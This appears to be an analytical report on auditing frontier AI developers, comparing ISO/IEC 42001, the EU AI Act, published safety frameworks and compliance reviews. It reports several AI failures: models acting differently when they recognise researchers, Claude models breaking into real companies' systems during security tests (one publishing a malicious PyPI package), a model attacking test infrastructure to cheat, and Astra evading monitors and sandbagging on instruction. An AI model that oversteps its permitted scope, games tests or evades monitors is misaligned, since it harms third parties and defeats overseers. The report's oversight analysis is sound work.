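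When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher or to work for certain AI organisations, some leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, reported less confidence about their own behaviour. They were also sometimes less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, and they reasoned more often before answering. The effects varied between models and between individuals. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers and the head of Transluce, told Krywko that the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones don't, so a tester cannot rule out the effect by reading the reasoning.

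Tests can make a model look either worse or better than it is. If a model is less suspicious of a famous researcher, it may help that researcher with a harmful request it would refuse from a stranger, and the test will overstate the danger. If it also takes more care over the researcher's questions, the same test could make it look more reliable than it is for everyone else. Small average effects probably matter little when a model fails a test by a wide margin, but they matter more when a company is just inside its own limit.

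Auditors could run some of their tests from ordinary customer accounts and compare the results. Chiodo goes further and wants to sample a model's behaviour when nothing suggests that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that sampling real conversations does not let a tester anticipate problems. Both have a point, and an auditor with enough time would sample real conversations and also test for problems in advance. Records from before an audit have the advantage that neither the staff nor the model can have adjusted their behaviour to an auditor who had not yet arrived.

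### Claude models in other companies' systems

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. It started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day.

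In every test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
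- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for the Python programming language. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

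The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it in the first search and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. (The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests, in which it had given the model internet access on purpose.)

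In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September it had changed its assessment, having found that the models' reasoning was biased, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a badly configured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

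Anthropic's certificate was probably in force throughout. It was announced in January 2025, and such certificates are normally valid for three years. The company's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance registry dates from October 2025, and its help page for commercial products still listed ISO/IEC 42001 in July 2026. It is unknown whether the certificate covered these tests. The announcement mentions testing, but not security tests of unreleased models or tests in a partner's environment. The scope statement might show whether they were covered, and if it does not, Schellman or Anthropic could clarify.

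If the tests were in scope, an auditor could have asked who checked before each series of tests that the environment had no internet access, and asked to see the record. The Annex A control on dividing responsibilities with third parties would have justified asking Anthropic and Irregular the same question separately, which might have exposed the misunderstanding. A better check would have been to ask an engineer to try opening an outside website from the test machine, which takes about a minute. In July, Anthropic wrote that careful checks of internet access and live monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

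*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic in April began a large effort to strengthen its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An auditor could have noticed the gap by comparing the plan with a list of places where powerful models ran.

Even a competent auditor might not have found all this. The auditor would have had to choose security testing from dozens of possible subjects, and possibly persuade Irregular to open its systems. An audit in 2025 would also have come before any of the four incidents. Reading transcripts at random would have been nearly useless, because a sample of 100 from the 141,006 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the six that Anthropic found.

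A certification auditor could not have been expected to discover the biased reasoning, because Anthropic's own pre-release testing, by people who know the models far better, had not revealed how serious it was. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. At most, an auditor could have noticed that Anthropic had already published milder examples of both behaviours, and asked where they appeared in the risk register.

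The next audit should be more demanding. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to be collectively able to trace signs of serious incidents to the relevant parts of the management system. Auditors also have more to check, because Anthropic now asks partners who test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, state in the instructions what the model may attack, and stop any run that goes outside those limits. Each of these steps can leave a dated record. METR's investigation can go further, because its agreement with Anthropic covers a wide range of transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, two and a half times as long as one person would take to complete 16 auditor days.

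### Compliance with the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not show that a company complies with the EU AI Act. BSI, which sells the certification, tells customers that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". Certification can still help with compliance, since a company that has documented its risks and set clear responsibilities has less left to do.

Under EU law, if a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not bring this "presumption of conformity" under the AI Act, as CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* points out. The adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard does not change this.

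European standards bodies wrote a different standard, EN 18286:2026 (prEN 18286 in draft), to support Article 17 of the EU AI Act. That article requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to have a quality management system, and the standard specifies one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July.

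EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, so neither publication nor an "in force" date is enough. Sources disagree about its status. Digital Policy Alert lists it as a harmonised standard in force since 14 October 2026, while iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from before publication, marks it "Not Harmonized". The conflict may arise because people use "harmonised" both for a standard written at the EU's request and for one that already gives a presumption of conformity. Lumenova AI, a vendor whose page dates from November 2025 but includes later updates, reported after the standard's publication that the EU had not yet cited it in the Official Journal. A company that wants to rely on the standard should check the Official Journal first.

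ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives and choose its controls. According to the law firm CMS, the draft of EN 18286 instead defined "quality" as complying with the law and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could build the draft's requirements into an existing quality system, but it had to include all of the standard's controls.

Even with a citation, EN 18286 would cover only part of the Act. Lumenova AI says the intended presumption would apply to Article 17(1) and one sentence of Article 11, on technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC expects other standards to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. A frontier developer could therefore follow EN 18286 for a hiring tool and still have to show by other means that it meets its obligations for the underlying model.

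## How published safety frameworks differ from the standard

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company decide how much risk is acceptable and keep that decision private. A frontier developer that publishes a safety framework discloses part of that decision, for a short list of severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first frontier developers to publish one, and all three have since revised theirs. They agree that a more dangerous model needs stronger safeguards, but disagree about which dangers need a threshold and how firmly to commit to the safeguards.

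### Risks, thresholds and safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has four capability thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.
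- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- A model could automate AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause.

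Anthropic uses "doubles" to mean that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If the effective computing power behind models normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate, not 18-fold.

Each threshold has its own safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections, which include filters against dangerous requests, access controls, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. For new weapons, it extends protections of at least the same strength to more uses of the model. For sabotage, it mainly promises to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. The list for automated research is the longest and includes ambitious security projects, central logs of all critical AI development, and a published risk report that at least one outside expert reviews.

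Anthropic publishes its own plans alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold for new weapons, it expects adequate security to be roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND, but its own plan for that threshold does not include that level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. Before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, because a model this capable could do damage inside the company.

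Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the misuse of models for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as models that speed up AI research or escape human control. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the April update added another set of capability levels and raised the security standard to cover insiders and well-funded non-state groups. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google cannot release a model broadly until an internal body approves a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough.

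The most important difference between the lists is that OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks and Anthropic has none. Anthropic has safeguards against cyber misuse but has not tied them to a threshold in this policy. Google covers manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 because it thought persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

### Who decides and who can change the rules

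In all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
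| Who oversees them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | A committee of the board | Mostly internal |
| How rivals affect the commitments | Promises to delay a model depend on what rivals do | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Google says its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them |

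Anthropic gives the most detail about its decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report and decide whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead only when the case for it rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

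Anthropic needs its board's approval to change the policy itself, and the board must consult the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences, so outsiders can follow the changes but cannot veto them. The analysis of Google's framework describes the new governance section as thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

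### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked the clause to competitive pressure.

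Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy required the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with plans that Anthropic expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do, and recommendations for the industry that it cannot promise to follow alone.

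Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model apply only to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

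Neither promise applies when a close rival is careless. In that case Anthropic does not have to wait, but if it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and wants to go ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must publish its reasoning and say what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will set the pace of development, and the careful company will lose its ability to study the most capable models. This is a serious argument, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little. But every company in a race can make the same argument about the others. The conditions also depend on facts about rivals' unreleased models and private safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often have to guess.

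Other revisions went in both directions:

- In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a way around the filters than through theft.
- In September 2025, Google expanded the list of risks in its framework and refined its assessment process, as Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced.
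- In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.
- In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the automated-research threshold. If AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because something else slows it down, the model has not crossed the threshold. The company also limited its promise to share fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, but began requiring itself to disclose redactions in the public version.

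Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and version 3.1 made this explicit. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (reported in Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is some evidence that a company can act cautiously without an unconditional promise. But without such a promise, outsiders cannot hold the company to pausing again.

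### The frameworks beside the standard

The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the three frameworks.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | The three safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | How an organisation manages its AI work | A developer's most capable models |
| Risks | Any the company identifies, for itself, individuals or society | A short list of severe risks |
| Who sets the bar | The company, in risk criteria it can keep private | The company, in thresholds it publishes |
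| Evidence needed | Records showing that staff followed procedures and checked the controls | Tests of the model, expert judgement and an argument that the safeguards are strong enough |
| What is published | The certificate; the audit report and risk criteria usually stay private | The framework and, in varying detail, reports on models |
| Who checks | An independent certification body, about once a year | Mainly the company; Anthropic also promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures |
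| Who can amend it | ISO and IEC amend the standard; the company amends its own policies | The company |
| What follows a failure | A recorded nonconformity, a correction and possibly the loss of the certificate | Whatever the company has promised, such as an investigation; in some places, legal penalties |

The frameworks are stronger on dangers that come from the model itself. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 without asking whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, provided its method for identifying risks was otherwise sound. A framework specifies that question in advance, along with what the company will do depending on the answer.

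The frameworks also lead companies to publish much more than the standard does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes dozens of pages to whether its models might commit sabotage. It divides the argument into eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. Customers who disagree can point to the claim they doubt, which they usually can't do with a certificate because they have no argument to examine.

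Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its filters on chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires objectives, but a company need not publish them. However, Anthropic assessed this result itself, while a certification auditor would ask to see the comparison between the method and the participants.

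The standard has stronger requirements than the published frameworks for keeping records and assigning responsibilities. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times had reported that it did so in July, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, so outsiders had to choose between the two accounts. A certification auditor whose audit covered this work could ask who held each responsibility before and after July, interview those people, and check whether any required task had been left undone.

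The standard is also strong on correcting lapses, as an episode at Anthropic illustrates. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed several lapses, according to Anthropic (2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It began tracking the missing techniques and extended the deadline to six months, because the shorter interval had made its teams rush.

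The longer interval may well have produced better evaluations. ISO/IEC 42001 would allow the same change, since a company sets its own intervals. But the company would also have to take the corrective steps in clause 10, and an outside auditor could check each one. Without that check, it is hard to tell whether a company has improved a bad rule or relaxed one it found inconvenient.

### A model that crosses a cyberattack threshold

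On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, as it explained in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets the Critical threshold if it satisfies either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
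- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The framework began to affect OpenAI's work before the company was sure. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, in an incident that did not involve Astra. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

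OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser layer that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system.

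OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it two days later. Before the release, it had to judge whether its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised or manipulative requests for help with cyberattacks in tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, although it acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

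OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this under instruction and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

The framework sets no numerical threshold for these results. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI had other filters behind them. OpenAI itself judged whether this sufficiently minimised the risk from its own product, four weeks after the first warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards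 did not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide. But it welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company, which the earlier version had barely covered.

If OpenAI's development work fell within the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a model with abilities such as finding unknown flaws in browsers would be a significant change. The company would have to assess the risks and the impact on people, choose controls, and have a designated manager accept the remaining risk. The standard would not classify that ability as dangerous or require a delay, and the company could release the model under the standard if its own criteria allowed it.

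But if OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold into those criteria, the auditors could check whether it had kept to it. They could ask for:

- the record of the decision on the night of 6 August and the test results behind it;
- a list of all work that used Astra, with the date each item stopped and the evidence that it met the new security requirements before it restarted;
- the name of the manager who accepted the remaining risk, with a date before the release;
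- a demonstration of the monitoring. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, so an engineer could trigger a harmless alert while the auditor times the response.

Auditors might learn most from an earlier failure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. If the company's rules required monitoring for such a model, the auditors would record a nonconformity. OpenAI would then have to look for other models it had underestimated as well as fix the case that became public.

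OpenAI made a broad correction in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. On outside checks, OpenAI wrote only that it intends to involve external organisations.

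Timing is another advantage of the framework. The Astra case took 27 days from the first warning to the release, while certification auditors usually come once a year. They would probably have arrived after the release, when they could check whether OpenAI had followed its rules but could no longer affect the decision. The same hacking skills alone would not have crossed any of Anthropic's four thresholds, so its policy would not have required it to respond as OpenAI did. A customer worried about cyberattacks needs to check which risks a framework covers before asking whether the company follows it.

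The case also strained the framework. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the document to cover training as well as release and to suit more capable models. This was reasonable, since most of the framework was written before models could attack outsiders during development. But this was the first time a model had come near the framework's highest threshold, and within two weeks OpenAI had decided that the rules needed changing.

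### What a systematic scoring found

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and none scored above 35%. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them, and governs the process. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve frameworks could have scored 52%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting each other's practices, and the rest comes from practices that none of them had adopted.

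The most common gaps in published safety frameworks concern questions that ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves to the company. Few frameworks put a number on tolerable risk or specify the abilities at which development must stop, and few describe a systematic search for risks nobody has thought of yet. The standard would help with that search because it requires a repeatable process for identifying risks, but it would not supply a number for tolerable risk.

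The companies have mostly responded to the demand for precision by arguing that the science is too immature. Anthropic says in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough. It has therefore replaced fixed lists of controls with a requirement for strong arguments. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty about tests, but it does not explain why a company cannot say how much risk it would accept if the risk could be measured.

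The scores assess the companies' documents rather than their conduct. They date from 2025, so they do not cover Anthropic's rewrite or Google's update of April 2026. Under the same criteria, Anthropic would probably lose points for its weaker promise to pause and might gain some for its risk reports and outside reviews.

### When publication becomes a legal duty

California and New York have turned parts of this voluntary practice into law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be breaking the law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the trade publication The Paypers.

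| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Developer must publish it | Developer must publish it |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Fines under the New York law can reach $1 million for a first violation. For a company with billions in revenue, that is small compared with the value of releasing a model early. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rules may harm the company more than the fine.

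Neither law specifies where a developer must set its thresholds. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. California still has to work out how detailed a framework must be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. If it accepts vague frameworks, a company could comply by promising very little. Requiring companies to keep their promises gives them a reason to make fewer, although Anthropic attributes the February rewrite of its own framework to competition.

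A company's legally binding document may also differ from its best-known one. Anthropic's policy uses its own definition of catastrophic risk, and the company addresses the legal definition, where it differs, in separate compliance documents. Similarly, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may have no legal force, so a customer or regulator who finds that a company has broken a promise should check which document contains it.

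## Auditing a company against its own safety framework

California requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a regulator can rarely tell from outside whether a company has done so. In a compliance review, an outside reviewer uses the framework as the audit criteria and looks inside the company for evidence of compliance. Homewood and colleagues found several scholars who recommended such reviews but no practical guidance on running one, so they wrote a guide that divides the job into six decisions.

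### Six decisions

The table shows the lightest and the most demanding option that Homewood and colleagues suggest for each decision.

| Decision | Minimal | Comprehensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reviews | A Big Four accounting firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
| What information they see | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also internal procedures, daily work, models and technical systems |
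| How they assess compliance | Grade each promise as the company wrote it | Turn the promises into a detailed set of controls and test those |
| What the company discloses | That a review took place | A public summary, with fuller results in confidence for customers, industry bodies and governments |
| What happens after a failure | No delay to any work | A delay to certain actions, such as releases, until the company complies in key areas |
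| When reviews happen | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months |

No type of firm is good at everything a reviewer has to do. The Big Four have checked compliance in many industries and handle secrets for banks and defence companies, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but in 2025 they had no experience of compliance reviews. Firms that specialise in auditing AI often work with ISO/IEC 42001, but mostly for companies that use models rather than train them. A law firm can offer legal privilege, which in many jurisdictions protects what staff tell its lawyers. This may make staff more open, but it would also help the company keep a bad result secret.

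How much a reviewer can conclude depends largely on what information they see. Suppose a company has promised to test every model for dangerous abilities before release. An organisation chart shows who is responsible for the tests. Procedures and approval emails show how the company handled particular releases. The reviewer can also watch a release to see whether staff follow the procedure, and read system logs or repeat a test to check whether the reported result is real. Each step gives stronger evidence than the last but exposes more of the company's secrets.

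A reviewer can grade a company's promises directly, which takes little work and is easy for outsiders to follow but leaves much open to interpretation. The reviewer can instead use controls, which take longer to write but are easier to test. A third method is to grade the maturity of each process on five levels. For example, if a company promised to forecast when its models will reach a capability threshold, it would be at level 1 if it made few or no forecasts. At level 3, it would make them consistently and use them in its decisions, and at level 5 its forecasters would consistently match the world's best. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because only one of the levels corresponds to compliance.

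A company should decide before the review which failures would delay which actions, or it will be tempted to decide after seeing the results. Even the comprehensive option does not delay every action until the company complies in every area. A rule that strict would give the company a strong reason to comply, but also a reason to patch each problem as fast as possible and dispute the findings it disliked.

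Annual reviews leave long gaps at a company that releases models every few months, and staff may behave differently when they know a reviewer is coming. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by events such as a planned release or a serious incident. These would put staff on their best behaviour when the risk was highest. For a frontier developer, an annual review plus a short one whenever a model nears a threshold seems better than either alone. OpenAI's Astra went from first warning to release in 27 days, so a developer would need to have the reviewer under contract beforehand.

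A company can mix light and demanding options, but they have to suit each other. Paying an evaluation firm to read organisation charts would be a waste, for example. If the company took the minimal option every time, outsiders would have almost nothing to rely on. An accountant could read the charts and mark a vague promise as kept, and the company could then announce that it had been reviewed. A stage 2 audit for ISO/IEC 42001 provides better evidence, because the auditors have to interview staff and examine records.

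### Costs, leaks and silence

Reviewers' fees rise with the time they spend, and the review also takes time from managers, engineers and lawyers. Some of these costs stay the same however small the review is, so they are hardest for small developers to afford. A company can save money by naming one person to handle the reviewer's requests, bringing in its lawyers early, and reviewing itself first so it does not pay an outsider to find obvious gaps.

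Security is a harder problem. A reviewer may learn where a company's defences are weak, how it trains its models and when it plans to release them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count covers third parties in general, so it does not show how often reviewers leak. Companies can still borrow precautions from banking and defence:

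- They can vet reviewers as they vet their own staff.
- They can give each reviewer access only to the files needed for that person's part of the job, and log every file the reviewer opens.
- They can keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room and escort visitors.
- They can withhold a few especially sensitive sources, as long as the reviewer reports the gap.

These precautions slow the review, and the last one can defeat its purpose if the company withholds the most important evidence. But reviewers may find weaknesses that the company can then fix. Anthropic and OpenAI already let outsiders examine their security, so they evidently think such reviews can be worthwhile.

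Staff may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Many also stand to gain financially from a release. Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a record showing that the company knew about a danger and did little could help prove negligence. Anonymous interviews, whistleblower protections, and a clear statement of what staff may tell the reviewer would help. A reviewer who suspects that staff are withholding information can also rely more on system logs.

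### One promise as a set of controls

Anthropic promises in version 3.4 of its policy that when staff report a possible breach, it will "promptly investigate, take appropriate and proportional corrective action if it is substantiated", and keep a record of the report and the findings. The promise is a good test case because it applies to every other promise in the policy. In March 2026, the company published a more detailed procedure for these reports. A reviewer should start with that procedure, since it may already define some of the terms. The controls below are one possible way to turn the promise into specific requirements, and their deadlines are invented.

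| Part of the promise | Control | Evidence | What remains a judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving a report | Every channel feeds a single register within one working day | The register, and test messages the reviewer sends through each channel | Very little |
| "promptly investigate" | Someone with no stake in the case starts within 5 working days and finishes within 30, or an executive records why not | Dates in the case files and emails | Whether 5 days is prompt |
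| "substantiated" | The investigator applies a written standard of proof, and a second person checks every rejection | Rejected cases, some of which the reviewer decides afresh | Whether the standard of proof is too high |
| "appropriate and proportional corrective action" | A written scale links the severity of a breach to a minimum action and a deadline | The decision, and proof of the action, such as a changed release rule | Whether the scale is strict enough |
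| Keeping a record | Each file contains the report, the evidence, the finding and the reasons | The files | Very little |

Suppose staff at a company with this promise filed 12 reports last year. The reviewer can read every file, which avoids the sampling problem. The company started nine investigations within five working days, two on the eighth day and one on the forty-first. Three of the 12 started late under the five-day control, but only one would be late under a ten-day control. If the reviewer instead judged directly whether each investigation started "promptly", the company could argue that even 41 days was prompt for a complicated case, and the reviewer would have no rule to cite.

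The company can define "promptly" by setting a deadline, but "appropriate" is much harder to define. Suppose the report that waited 41 days was correct, and staff had released a model without one of the required safety tests. The company's scale classes a missed test as a procedural breach, for which the minimum action is a reminder to staff. If the company sends the reminder on time, a compliance reviewer has to record that it followed its rule. In an adequacy review, the reviewer could object that a reminder is too weak a response to releasing a model without a required safety test, and that the scale needs changing.

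An auditor cannot find a company in breach of a clause that only gives it an option. Anthropic, for example, promises to tell its board promptly if a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, and adds that it "may provide public notice". It complies with the public notice clause whether or not it publishes a notice. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such options with commitments that apply under stated conditions. A company could, for instance, promise to publish a notice within 30 days whenever it releases a model without a required safeguard.

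Protection from retaliation is also hard to test, although the wording is clear enough. A reviewer could compare the pay and promotion of people who filed reports with those of their colleagues, but a handful of cases would prove little, and the reviewer cannot make the comparison for people who reported anonymously.

A precisely worded commitment can still be impossible to verify, as Anthropic found in its 2024 review of its own compliance. Its first policy had mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin for how much a model could grow before the next round of tests. The evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and the company admitted that it had no technique that could predict one with confidence. Anthropic had also changed a test of how well models act on their own, and could not tell from its ambiguous policy whether it should have updated the policy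 too. A reviewer would have had trouble judging compliance in either case.

Translating a framework's promises into controls creates another chance to weaken them. Homewood and colleagues would let the company or a hired firm write the controls, so a company could quietly turn "promptly" into "within 90 days". The reviewer should compare each control with the original promise before testing it, and the company should publish the two side by side. A firm that wrote the controls should not then review them.

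### What companies have promised and published

Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had promised third-party compliance reviews by 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. OpenAI had promised outside audits of only its security controls.

Anthropic commits to a roughly annual review of whether it followed its policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and the company does not promise to publish the result or name the reviewer. The policy's change log, which runs to May 2026, includes the internal review from 2024 but no result from an outside one. Anthropic and G42 may each have completed an outside review privately.

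The outside reviews that have appeared in public mostly address a different question, which is whether a company's argument about risk is sound.

| Review | Reviewer | Access | Published result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
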